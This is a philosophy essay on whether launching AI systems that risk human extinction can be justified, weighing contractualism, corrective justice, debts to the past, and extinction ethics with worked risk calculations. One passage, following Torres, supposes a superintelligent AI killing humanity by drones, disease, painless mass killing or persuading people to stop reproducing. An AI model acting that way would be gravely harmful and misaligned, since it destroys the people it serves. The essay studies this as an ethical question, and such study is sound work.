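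### Two ways of judging a risk

The test is easy to apply when we know who will lose what, but nobody knows whether the launch will fail. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends an ex ante version of contractualism, on which a person's complaint depends on their prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection, so about 1,000 will die.

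Suppose a healthy life scores 10, life with a paralysed leg scores 8, and death scores 0. For a child named Ann, the safe vaccine gives an expected score of 8 and the riskier one 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier one. The same is true for every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. Frick concludes that they should use the riskier vaccine.

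Ex post contractualism, which Scanlon favoured in 1998, is based on how people will actually fare. If the doctors give a million children the riskier vaccine, some are virtually certain to die. A child who dies loses far more than a child with a paralysed leg, so on this view the doctors must choose the vaccine that leaves a million children disabled.

That is hard to accept, and the same reasoning would ban driving. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob benefits from cars all his life until a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. His early death is worse than any inconvenience other people would suffer without cars, so he seems entitled to reject any principle that permits driving. Some ex post theorists therefore discount each complaint according to how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran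 2022) gives the example of a new flight path with a small chance of a crash that kills an islander. The discount makes the islander's complaint weak enough to allow the flights. But it barely weakens the complaint against driving, because in a city with millions of drivers someone will almost certainly be killed.

Rüger's main objection to the ex ante version involves a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots Zeta, whose glass is too thin to stop a bullet, or shoots at the other 25. Their thicker glass will save them, but the splinters will disfigure them slightly and lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse, he will kill everyone. Contractualists save Zeta, because her complaint is far stronger than anybody else's.

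Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the thin glass. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of dying and an expected score of 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's expected score is 9.52. Sacrificing the person behind the thin glass is therefore in every hostage's interest, so ex ante contractualism requires it. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make any difference. With 20 hostages instead of 26, the same calculation would favor saving the person behind the thin glass, although nobody's possible injury would have changed. Rüger considers this dependence on the number of hostages the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid.

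*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, but that a fully ex ante contractualism is hard to tell apart from adding up harms and benefits. According to the encyclopedia, most contractualists, now including Scanlon, prefer the ex ante version or a mixture. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a mixture that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

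### When everyone dies together

In ordinary social risks, each person's chance of dying is tiny, but somebody's death is almost certain. If *n* people each face an independent risk *q*, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a million children at 0.1% each, that is practically 100%. The ex ante version is based on the 0.1% and the ex post version on the 100%, so they reach opposite conclusions. But if an AI system will kill either everyone or no one, the chance that somebody dies is the same as each person's chance of dying.

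*Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* (Curran) shows how correlation between risks affects ex post complaints. Suppose 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die, which gives about 5,000 complaints of death at nearly full strength. If the disease will instead strike either everybody or nobody, there are 100 million complaints, each with only 0.005% of the strength of a complaint against certain death.

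The same change reverses the ex post verdict on the vaccines. Suppose the riskier vaccine comes in a single batch, which has a 99.9% chance of protecting every child and a 0.1% chance of protecting none. The expected number of deaths is still 1,000. Compared with the safe vaccine, the riskier one now gives each child a 0.1% chance of losing 8 points, a complaint of 0.008 against the riskier vaccine, and a 99.9% chance of gaining 2 points, a complaint of almost 2 against the safe one. So ex post contractualism now permits the riskier vaccine, as the ex ante version already did.

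An ex post contractualist must therefore forbid doctors to accept about 1,000 scattered deaths, yet may let them take a one-in-a-thousand chance that all million children die. This should worry safety advocates, who usually think a common catastrophe is worse than scattered deaths. Egalitarians can also prefer to risk the common catastrophe, but out of concern for equality. Ex post contractualists prefer it because they compare complaints one at a time, which leaves out how many people die, and they count only the probability that anyone does.

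Some of the usual objections to the ex ante version also don't apply to extinction. Rüger's hostages don't know which of them will die, but extinction kills everyone, so there is no uncertainty about who the victims will be. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of justified risks should receive compensation, but extinction would leave no one to compensate.

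Both versions normally use probabilities that reflect what people know. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead recommends discounting complaints by objective risk. If an AI system's design already determines whether it will kill everyone, its objective chance of doing so is close to either one or zero. Each 20-year-old then has either an overwhelming complaint or almost none, and the developer cannot tell which before he launches the system.

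### The launch case, one person at a time

Each 20-year-old in the launch case has 60 years left without a launch and can expect 80(1 − *p*) years with one. Her ex ante complaint against launching is the difference, 80*p* − 20, so she has no complaint until the risk passes 25%. The 79-year-old can expect 21(1 − *p*) years instead of one, and her complaint against holding back is 20 − 21*p*. The strongest complaints on the two sides permit a launch when

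80*p* − 20 ≤ 20 − 21*p*, that is, when *p* ≤ 40/101 ≈ 39.6%.

Judged ex post, the largest loss from launching is 60 years, which a young person suffers with probability *p*. The largest loss from holding back is the 20 years that a successful launch would have added, with probability 1 − *p*. So a launch is permissible when

60*p* ≤ 20(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≤ 25%.

If losses were not discounted by their probability, a loss of 60 years would always outweigh a loss of 20, and the developer could not launch even if the risk were one in a billion.

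| Risk | Ex ante complaint against launching | Ex ante complaint against holding back | Ex post complaint against launching | Ex post complaint against holding back | Change in summed expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 17.9 | 6 | 18 | +1,206 |
| 30% | 4 | 13.7 | 18 | 14 | −382 |
| 40% | 12 | 11.6 | 24 | 12 | −1,176 |

At a 30% risk, summed years and the ex post version both favour holding back, while the ex ante version permits the launch. The 99 young people can expect to lose four years each, or 396 in total, but contractualists may not add those losses together, and the old woman's 13.7 years outweigh each of them separately. The ex ante limit would still be 39.6% if there were 99 million 20-year-olds. If everyone were 20, the limit would be 25% on both versions, so under the ex ante version, including one old woman raises the risk that everyone else must accept.

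Frick has acknowledged a similar problem. In a case that Rüger describes, a miner named Jones will die unless his rescuers spend money that could make the mine safer for others. If the safer mine would save two of 100 other miners on average, Frick would still rescue Jones, because nobody else has as strong a complaint. If it would save 20 of 1,000 on average, he lets a concern for people's overall well-being override the contractualist case for rescuing Jones. A launch at a 30% risk would kill almost 30 young people on average, so he might forbid it for the same reason. But that reason depends on the total loss, and safety advocates were hoping for support that didn't.

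If complaints consist only of lost years, both versions permit a launch at Ord's figure of 10%. But Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single launches, so a developer who wants to launch at 10% needs a principle that lets others do the same. Suppose the launches carry independent risks and together add no more than 20 years to anyone's life. Three launches then bring the total risk to 27.1%, which is above the ex post limit, and five bring it to about 41%, which is above the ex ante limit too.

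### A possible gain against a possible death

The two versions disagree in the launch case because they treat a young person's possible gain differently. Her ex ante complaint of 80*p* − 20 is equal to

60*p* − 20(1 − *p*),

which is her possible loss minus her possible gain, each multiplied by its probability. At a 20% risk she can expect to lose 12 years and gain 16. The gain more than offsets the loss, so she has no complaint at all about a one-in-five chance of being killed.

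People often reason like this about their own lives, for instance when they agree to dangerous surgery. Contractualists have no general objection to it. They refuse to let one person's gain make up for another person's loss, but here both belong to the same person. However, she never receives both. If the launch fails, she dies at 20 and gets none of the extra years that were supposed to make the risk acceptable. An ex post contractualist considers the gain and the loss separately and asks whether her loss would be worse, after discounting, than the loss of a benefit to anyone.

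Some people bear a risk without gaining anything from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with air travel but lives under a flight path and is eventually killed by debris from a plane. Even before the accident, he could expect only danger from the flights. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, even when this imposes small risks on others. That reply is much weaker for a risk of extinction, because a failed AI launch would end everyone's pursuits, including Jeb's.

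Suppose one of the 20-year-olds in the launch case would gain nothing from success. Her ex ante complaint is 60*p*, so the launch is permissible only when 60*p* ≤ 20 − 21*p*, which gives a limit of about 24.7%. One such person is enough to cancel the old woman's effect on the limit. Scanlon relies on reasons that people in a given position generally have, so a contractualist might dismiss her objection if she gained nothing only because her tastes were eccentric. But she might gain nothing because she is poor and the new treatments will never reach her, and a great many people may be in that position.

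### Counting harm for more than lost benefits

A failed launch would kill the 20-year-olds, whereas holding back would only fail to save the 79-year-old. A contractualist could therefore give complaints against being harmed more weight than complaints against not being helped. Scanlon leaves room for this by suggesting that the principles nobody could reasonably reject might include one on which the value of saving others does not justify killing someone. Let *h* be the factor by which complaints against being harmed count for more.

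The limit on *p* depends on when the ex ante contractualist applies the weight *h*. If she first offsets each young person's possible gain against her possible death and then multiplies the remainder by *h*, the launch is permissible when *h*(80*p* − 20) ≤ 20 − 21*p*. This limit never falls below 25%, however large *h* is, because the young have no complaint to multiply until *p* exceeds 25%. To get a lower limit, she has to weight the possible death before offsetting it, which gives *p* ≤ 40/(40 + 61*h*). The ex post limit becomes 1/(1 + 3*h*), the same formula as on McCarthy's view, with *h* in place of his ratio of good to burden.

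| Weight on harm | Ex ante, weighted after offsetting | Ex ante, weighted before offsetting | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 39.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 17.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 26.8% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 0.65% | 0.33% |

Giving deaths extra weight before offsetting them against benefits undermines the best argument for the ex ante version. At a 10% risk, a launch adds 12 years to each 20-year-old's life expectancy and almost 18 to the old woman's. A contractualist who counts harm ten times as heavily as benefit must forbid the launch anyway, so she cannot tell each person that she did what was best for their prospects. That may be tolerable, since good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient either. But the patient's refusal is enough to rule out the operation, without any extra weight on harm.

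The weight needed can also be absurdly high. In the launch case, a weight of three lowers the ex post limit to 10%. But if everyone is like the average person in Bostrom's simplest model, each person loses 40 years if the launch fails and gains 1,360 if it succeeds, so both versions permit a launch with up to a 97% chance of failure, as his own calculation does. Lowering that limit to 10% takes a weight of 306. A contractualist who used the same weight in medicine would have to forbid a vaccine that killed one child in a million and saved 200 in a million. A weight of three is easier to defend, since it would only rule out a vaccine that saved fewer than three children for each one it killed.

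Contractualists must also justify the weight to the old woman, who would die at 80 because of it. They can point out that the developer would be saving her mostly at other people's risk. Scanlon's Rescue Principle makes it wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice, but it concerns sacrifices that rescuers make themselves. If the risk is 10%, she can reply that she isn't asking the young for a sacrifice, because they can all expect to live longer.

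Their best answer is that they want a say in whether anyone takes such a chance with their lives. Contractualists can count this as an objection in its own right, since people in general have reason to want control over the risks they face. The encyclopedia discusses officials who must remove hazardous waste from a city. The work will release dangerous chemicals, but the officials warn residents, who can protect themselves by staying indoors. A developer who launches a system that might kill everyone gives people no such chance to protect themselves.

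This objection can condemn a launch at a 10% risk without giving harm a large weight. It need not condemn every launch, because people already give up some control over very small risks, such as those from traffic. The old woman also has an objection about control, since other people's refusal would decide when she dies. To side with the young, contractualists have to hold that being unable to stop someone from endangering you is worse than being unable to make someone rescue you. Rights views start from that distinction, but contractualists need to show that the old woman could not reasonably reject it.

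## Repair for past wrongs

Contractualists compare what each person stands to gain or lose from a launch, starting from everyone's current position. Corrective justice also considers how people got there. It involves a wrongdoer, a victim, a debt that the wrong created, and a remedy that would settle the debt. The Dutch tax authority, for example, wronged families by falsely accusing them of fraud. It owes them the money it took, and something more for the poverty it pushed them into. The remedy might be a refund with compensation and an apology.

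The pattern is harder to apply to slavery or colonial conquest, because the original wrongdoers and victims are dead. Structural accounts of repair deal with this by making living people responsible for repairing wrongs that are still going on. *A path to repair of the past* gives the example of the banlieues, the poor districts around French cities, which the political theorist Alasia Nuti treats as a present injustice that continues an older one.

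The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò goes further in *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022). He argues that the slave trade and colonialism built a world order that still distributes advantages and disadvantages unjustly, and that reparation is a forward-looking project of building a just order in its place. People who hold the advantages should carry most of the burden, whether or not they did wrong themselves. Táíwò includes climate policy in the project because a hotter world would deepen the old inequalities. A government could refund the Dutch families within a year, but a just world order might take generations to build, so Táíwò's kind of repair requires humanity to survive much longer.

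### The argument from unpaid debts

The safety advocates' premise that extinction would end every project of repair can be turned into an argument against risky AI development:

1. Some people and institutions owe repair.
2. Repair needs living claimants to receive it and living debtors to provide it.
3. Human extinction would leave neither.
4. So anyone who owes repair must not risk extinction.

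Critics of expected value already accept that many institutions owe repair, but it is less clear that AI developers do. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and took no part in colonial rule. On a backward-looking account, it owes repair only for wrongs it has committed or inherited responsibility for. On Táíwò's forward-looking account, it could owe a great deal, because its wealth and computing power depend on a world order that slavery and colonialism helped to build. The argument therefore applies to far more developers on the forward-looking account.

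The claim that repair needs living claimants is slightly too strong. Britain pardoned the mathematician Alan Turing in 2013, 59 years after his death, and many people thought the pardon did something for him. Dees (2019, Journal of Medicine and Philosophy) defends the view that we can harm the dead, and if we can, perhaps we can also make amends to them. But somebody still has to do so, so extinction would end this kind of repair too.

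The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that debtors have a duty to stay able to pay. This seems right, since a man who owes his neighbour $10,000 and gambles the money away has wronged her, even if the loan isn't due until next year.

Given this duty, it matters less whether extinction would cancel debts or leave them unpaid. If an asteroid killed everyone, we would naturally say that the debts had lapsed, since nobody had failed to do anything they should have done. But a debtor who burns the money he owes has made payment impossible by his own act. Likewise, a developer who owes repair and knowingly risks everyone's life breaches his duty when he takes the risk, whatever happens to the debt afterwards. The argument therefore supports the wrongness claim better than the ranking claim, since a debtor only has to take reasonable care against dangers he didn't create.

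On some theories of repair, the debt depends on there being later generations. According to Australian Book Review's summary, the philosopher Janna Thompson argues that people should put right old wrongs because otherwise they could not count on later generations to put right the wrongs done to them. A generation that knew it was the last would have no successors to count on, so it would seem to owe nothing to the victims of its predecessors. That is hard to accept, because if your grandfather stole a family's farm, they don't lose their claim to it when an asteroid is due in 30 years.

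In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) argues that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut short valuable projects such as science, but denies that our reasons to rectify past wrongs are reasons to perpetuate the species. Knutzen names Ord as someone who thinks they are. On Knutzen's view, reasons of justice are conditional: if humanity continues, its institutions should be fair. Similarly, parents have a duty to feed their children, but this duty gives nobody a reason to have children.

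Knutzen is right about a peaceful extinction. If everyone alive decided to have no children, debtors could still repay every living claimant before the last person died. But a failed AI launch would kill claimants before they were repaid. Similarly, the parents' duty gives nobody a reason to have children, but it does give parents a reason not to kill the children they have. So the appeal to repair counts against killing claimants who are alive now, but it does little to show that humanity should go on for another million years.

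### What the debt adds

Art and friendship require survival just as repair does, so a defender of the argument has to explain why debts are special. One answer is that failing to pay a debt wrongs a particular person, which giving up painting usually doesn't. But this extra wrong may be small. If a man murders his creditor and so never repays a loan, a court would add little to his sentence for the default.

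The argument is stronger when the earlier wrong also endangered people. Suppose a chemical company poisoned a village's wells and never paid for the damage. It now wants to build a new plant beside the village, with a small chance of an explosion. Anyone could object to that risk, but the villagers have a separate complaint that people without their history cannot make, which is that this company has no business putting them in danger again. People whose countries were conquered can make the same complaint if the conquerors' heirs now propose to risk everyone's life.

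The argument also applies differently to people who are owed repair and people who owe it. A creditor may forgive a loan or gamble with the money because it is hers, but her debtor may not gamble with what he owes her, even at excellent odds. So if people with claims to repair wanted to risk a launch for the sake of quicker development, the argument would not imply that they have a duty to refrain, though they would still be endangering everyone else.

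Someone who wants as much repair as possible might even favour the launch. Suppose a government has promised compensation to 1,000 elderly claimants but cannot afford to pay for 20 years. If 3% of the survivors die each year, about 544 will live to receive it. A new AI system would let the government pay everyone next year, when 970 are still alive, but with probability *p* it would kill everybody. The expected number of people paid is higher with the launch when

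(1 − *p*) × 970 > 544, that is, when *p* < 44%.

This is the same kind of reasoning as Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery, but with payments in place of years of life. To resist it, one has to treat repair as something to honour rather than promote. The government may not risk the claimants' lives to pay them sooner unless they agree, and if 1,000 claimants agreed, their consent would not cover anyone else.

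Debtors who don't intend to pay are in a poor position to use the argument. Suppose a government has ignored a claim for two centuries, and there is a 5% chance that it will ever pay. A 10% risk of extinction lowers that chance to 4.5%. The claimants have much better reasons to object to dying than the loss of half a percentage point. Ord (2020) is more hopeful in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from *The Precipice*. He sees a clear decline in persecution over the centuries, though he grants that parts of the world have barely begun to change. If the trend continues, survival will probably bring more justice, but treating later generations more fairly is different from paying the people an institution has wronged.

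### Debts to people who made sacrifices

We may also owe something to people in the past who helped us. According to an online review of *The Precipice*, Ord argues that keeping the Earth safe for future generations is a way of "paying it forward" after our ancestors kept it safe for us. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue similarly that causing extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because earlier generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

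In the central example, a man called Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff wronged Michael by wasting the gift. The general principle is that when someone makes a great sacrifice beyond what duty requires, because they reasonably judge that it will let somebody else achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

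Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, disputes this. As Kaczmarek and Beard report her argument, nobody can betray a trust without a prior agreement, and we have no agreement with the dead. On this view, if you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping that they will start a college fund for their children, they don't betray you by renovating the kitchen instead. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice for them too. They think the neighbours' reasons to honour your trust come from your sacrifice rather than your wishes.

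Finneron-Burns also asks when a sacrifice counts as worthwhile. People who worked to abolish a disease have already saved millions of lives, so perhaps their sacrifices are already worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, with no cutoff. In their view, whether we must make it so depends on how much difference we would make, how much we would have to give up, and how well the duty fits what we would be willing to do anyway.

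Her remaining objection is that they assume people benefit from coming into existence with good lives, which many of their opponents deny. They reply that most of us think a person can be harmed by being created to suffer, so it would be odd to rule out the corresponding benefit. Under their argument, moreover, we would create happy people for the sake of the dead, whose sacrifices were meant to make such lives possible, rather than for the sake of the people created. With AI, they could avoid the dispute, because a failed launch would kill people who already exist, including many who owe their lives to earlier sacrifices. Those sacrifices would lose part of their point even if no future person counted.

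One of the argument's two weaknesses as an account of repair is that it covers only people who chose to give something up. Slaveholders took labour from enslaved people, who did not choose to sacrifice it for posterity. Someone who died fighting slavery has left us unfinished business in Kaczmarek and Beard's sense, but a person who died on a plantation without a chance to resist has not, although her claim to repair is at least as strong. We would have to return to corrective justice to include her.

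The other weakness is that Kaczmarek and Beard describe the duty as one to get as much value as possible from the sacrifice, which a developer could use to defend a launch. Suppose our ancestors' sacrifices made possible a future worth 100 units without advanced AI and 150 with it. If launching carries a 10% risk of extinction, its expected value is 135, so it seems to make their sacrifices more worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard limit how much we can owe to the past, but those limits protect the people who bear the duty and don't stop a developer from taking a good bet with what earlier generations left behind. Unless a beneficiary must also be careful with a gift, the debt to the past gives much the same answer as ranking options by expected value.

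### The comparison with climate justice

Work on climate change is the closest precedent for considering justice and extinction together. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) asks why activists constantly mention extinction while philosophers of climate justice rarely do. The explanation is that these philosophers set the limit on permissible harm far below extinction. Simon Caney considers a strict limit, that climate change must not worsen inequality, and a more modest one, that it must leave everyone able to get basic goods such as food, education and health care. Darrel Moellendorf holds that it must not set back the reduction of global poverty. A world that met any of these limits would be far from extinction, so these philosophers rarely need to discuss it.

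Likewise, an AI policy that satisfied the critics would stop systems from falsely accusing families long before it had to consider whether those systems might kill everyone. McLaughlin discusses extinction only because governments have failed to stay within the limits that justice sets, and considers three ways of connecting extinction to climate justice.

One option, which Frick has defended, is to say that humanity has a value of its own, which each generation has some reason to sustain. Risking extinction would then be a wrong beyond the suffering it causes. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much, because our duties to prevent the suffering are far weightier and would apply in any climate scenario that could plausibly end in extinction. Treating humanity as a single thing may also hide the injustices that divide people, and a list of its achievements may favour one culture. Knutzen addresses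 a similar worry about science, which privileged groups have sometimes pursued at the expense of other people's projects. The idea applies to AI as easily as to climate change, and the objection about suffering is a little weaker there, because an AI catastrophe could be sudden and so involve less suffering. But the idea does not depend on past wrongs.

Another connection comes from Samuel Scheffler, who argues that we depend on humanity's future to find value in our own lives. He thinks many of our activities would seem pointless if we learned that everyone was infertile and that humanity would die out with us. Threatening humanity's future could therefore harm people before anyone dies. McLaughlin looks for evidence in a global survey of young people, many of whom reported severe distress about the climate. The distress had not paralysed them, though, and some of it was probably fear for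 themselves and their families. This connection only partly applies to AI, because people who have heard about the danger may lose confidence in the future, but those who haven't would not be harmed in this way before a sudden catastrophe.

McLaughlin thinks the most promising connection concerns protest. If climate change could be catastrophic, that may help justify resistance that goes beyond peaceful, open lawbreaking. Andreas Malm, for example, defends deflating the tyres of high-emission cars if the owners are warned. McLaughlin takes no final position, and worries that appeals to an emergency could be used to justify too much and that militant acts might undermine a mass movement. The same argument can be made about AI, but with weaker factual support. Climate activists can point to harm that has already occurred and to a warming target that governments agreed on and are missing. AI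 has no comparable target, and experts disagree much more about the danger. AI companies also appeal to an emergency when they say they must launch before a less careful rival does, and anyone who distrusts that reasoning should also be wary when protesters use it.

None of the three connections makes avoiding extinction a form of repair. McLaughlin's first point about climate justice applies best here: a policy can avoid extinction and still fall far short of justice.

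### Peoples whose world has already ended

Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, observes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the hardships many others fear from the climate crisis, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the loss of their cultures. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, cites Whyte in a sharp criticism of Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. The definition covers only threats to humanity as a whole, so Bostrom classed the annihilation of a people as a "local" disaster, with several Native American nations as his example. He called such events tragic for those affected, but wrote that for humankind as a whole even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

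Defining extinction as distinct from genocide does no harm by itself. Extinction leaves nobody to recover, and a doctor who studies fatal diseases doesn't imply that blindness is trivial. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that genocide threatens the whole species, because its perpetrators want to remake humanity permanently. But some genocides have ended with the perpetrators' defeat, so this argument blurs a useful distinction. The remark about ripples, however, ranks the events by their effect on humanity's total prospects, and by that measure the destruction of a small nation hardly counts.

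Corrective justice gives a reason to object to this ranking. Expected value ordering compares options by their outcomes, and a past genocide is part of the outcome of every option. If it contributes a loss of *L*, then *L* appears in the totals for both launching and not launching, and it cancels out when we subtract one from the other. The loss then matters to the decision only through its present effects. But on a view that recognises debts, the genocide is one of the most important facts about the decision, because it determines who owes what to whom.

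McLaughlin acknowledges the grievance and has reservations about the term "existential risk" because of it. The term can also apply to a community or a nation. If a people of 5,000 lost its land and language, its members may reasonably think their world has already ended, and hear calls to protect "humanity" as calls to protect those who took the land.

They still object to extinction, which would kill the survivors and end their efforts to rebuild, but for them survival is not enough. Humanity might avoid extinction because a few governments and companies keep tight control of AI. If that control let them refuse every claim to land or compensation for the next thousand years, repair would be as impossible as after extinction, although the claimants would be alive. An advocate who fears extinction because it would prevent repair should therefore fear permanent domination too. Some safety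 advocates do, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. But he measures potential by how much humanity could achieve, and a rich and stable world that never repaired past wrongs might do well by that measure.

### Who decides and who pays

A view based on repair makes demands on AI developers that expected value ordering does not. One concerns who decides the remedy. Expected value ordering supports consulting victims when this improves decisions or prevents a backlash. Repair requires consultation because a wrongdoer who chooses the remedy alone is still deciding for his victims. If a company that poisoned a village's wells builds a sports hall when the villagers asked for clean water, it still owes them repair.

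This gives peoples with outstanding claims a special standing in decisions about AI risk. They could exercise it through their own governments and councils, which already negotiate over land, so this standing need not cause the stalemate that individual vetoes would. These bodies can settle a claim to a forest, but they have no more right than any other majority to accept a 10% chance that their people will die.

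Repair also affects who should pay for making AI safer. Climate philosophers disagree about whether the costs of cutting emissions should be divided by historical responsibility or by present wealth. Suppose AI safety measures cost $10 billion, and one company is responsible for half of the risk. If costs are divided by responsibility, the company pays $5 billion. If it threatened to cut its safety work unless taxpayers covered the whole bill, expected value ordering would allow taxpayers to pay because the threat changes the outcomes, while corrective justice would treat the threat as a further wrong.

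Historical responsibility fits AI less well than it fits climate change. Carbon dioxide released a century ago still warms the planet, whereas a model that a company retired two years ago may add nothing to the danger today. The company's more lasting contribution may be starting a race. But developers of advanced AI are usually rich, so those responsible tend to be those who can afford to pay. McLaughlin notes that Ord is wary of apportioning blame for existential risks and wants to keep the subject out of partisan politics. That may be good strategy, but anyone who thinks wrongdoers owe repair has to consider who is to blame.

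Restraint also does harm, and the harm may fall on people who are already owed something. If rich countries agreed to halt advanced AI, a poor country might lose medicines that it had no other way of getting. In climate talks, poorer countries have long objected when those who grew rich by burning fossil fuels ask others to do without them. They could similarly demand that countries already profiting from AI share its safer uses, such as narrow medical tools, as part of any agreement to stop. A halt that preserved the richer countries' lead and gave the others nothing might well reduce the risk of extinction, but it would also give those others a new claim to repair.

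## What extinction adds to the deaths of everyone alive

People who are owed repair object to extinction partly because it would kill them, as it would everyone else. Derek Parfit thought the worst part of extinction was that it would also prevent all later generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

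With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion and spares 80 million. If only the deaths of living people count, killing the first 7.92 billion is 99 times as bad as killing the remaining 80 million. But if those 80 million would rebuild and 100 trillion people would eventually follow, the figure from Greaves and MacAskill, killing them would eliminate more than 12,000 times as many present and future lives as killing the first 7.92 billion. Someone who ranks options by expected value and counts future lives therefore thinks extinction is bad almost entirely because it prevents future people from being born. Can rights, priority and justice views also give special weight to killing the last 1%?

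### Three kinds of view

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and sorts views about extinction into three kinds. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. Equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction is bad. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because it prevents what would have existed if humanity had survived, such as happy lives, art or a finished science. Pro-extinctionist views hold that a world without people would be better than one with them, for instance because life contains too much suffering or because humans destroy nature.

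Torres applies the three kinds of view to several ways a superintelligent AI might end humanity. It might use drones or engineered diseases, kill everyone at once without pain or warning, or persuade people to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years.

| | Violent killing | Instant, painless killing | Persuasion to stop having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Terrible if death harms the person who dies | Not bad if people choose freely |
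| Further-loss views | Terrible, and the loss of the future may be far worse than the deaths | Almost as bad as violent killing | Still very bad |
| Most pro-extinctionist views | Wrong, although the empty world afterwards is an improvement | Wrong, with the same improvement afterwards | Good |

Equivalence theorists disagree about instant killing because followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus deny that death harms anyone. They argue that the dead are not there to suffer it. A rights theorist need not settle that dispute, because a man who shoots his sleeping neighbour violates her right to life even if she feels nothing.

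Most pro-extinctionists can accept the wrongness claim and condemn a developer who risks killing eight billion people. The best known, David Benatar, wants humanity to end through people choosing not to have children, and he opposes killing. There are exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for engineered diseases to exterminate humanity for the sake of the environment.

Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, thinks it still gives us very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Extinction might also involve suffering that other disasters don't. After most disasters, people can take comfort in thinking that their children or their country will survive, but people who knew everyone was about to die could not. This would make extinction somewhat worse than Parfit's smaller war even on an equivalence view, though not if an AI killed everyone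 before they knew what was happening.

### Why the unborn seem to have no complaint

It is hard to say whom we wrong when we harm the distant future. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that makes people richer now but pollutes the soil, so that people in 2300 live to 60 instead of 80. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, and after enough generations the whole population consists of different people. A woman who dies at 60 in 2300 therefore cannot complain that the policy made her worse off, because her life is worth living and she would never have existed without the policy. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

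Extinction raises a further difficulty. The woman in 2300 exists and may have some other complaint about how the government treated her, but extinction leaves nobody in 2300 to complain.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that Scanlon's contractualism can accept only the last two. Apart from its effects on people, the end of civilisation is an impersonal loss, so nobody can object to it on her own behalf. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote two of her arguments against counting the loss to the unborn. The first is that if we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person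 never exists to bear a burden. The second is that existence is not one of a person's interests, because she has to exist before she can have any.

On this view, an AI that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people, but if everyone freely chose to have no children, they would wrong nobody. The view also makes Parfit's two wars, one killing 99% of people and the other killing everyone, almost equally hard to justify. Similarly, each person's risk of death would be 9.9% if an AI launch had a 10% chance of killing a randomly chosen 99% of people, and 10% if it had the same chance of killing everyone.

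Beard and Kaczmarek look for a way that people who are never born could have an objection. One possibility is that we can wrong people without harming them, as the man with the revolver wrongs his neighbour even though the chamber is empty. But his neighbour exists, and Finneron-Burns replies that only actual people can be in a position to demand a justification. Another possibility is to treat never existing as equivalent to a life that is neither good nor bad, so that anyone we fail to create loses a good life. But almost everything we do affects who will be born, so somebody could object to almost any principle, and no principle would survive Scanlon's test.

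Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existing can be good for someone without being *better* for her than never existing. A woman with a happy life benefits from existing. If her parents had never met, nobody would have been worse off, but nobody would have received that benefit either. Parfit's "wide person-affecting principle" therefore counts one outcome as worse in one way than another if it benefits people less, even when the people are different. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that we can fail to take the happy woman's interests into account by choosing an outcome in which she never lives.

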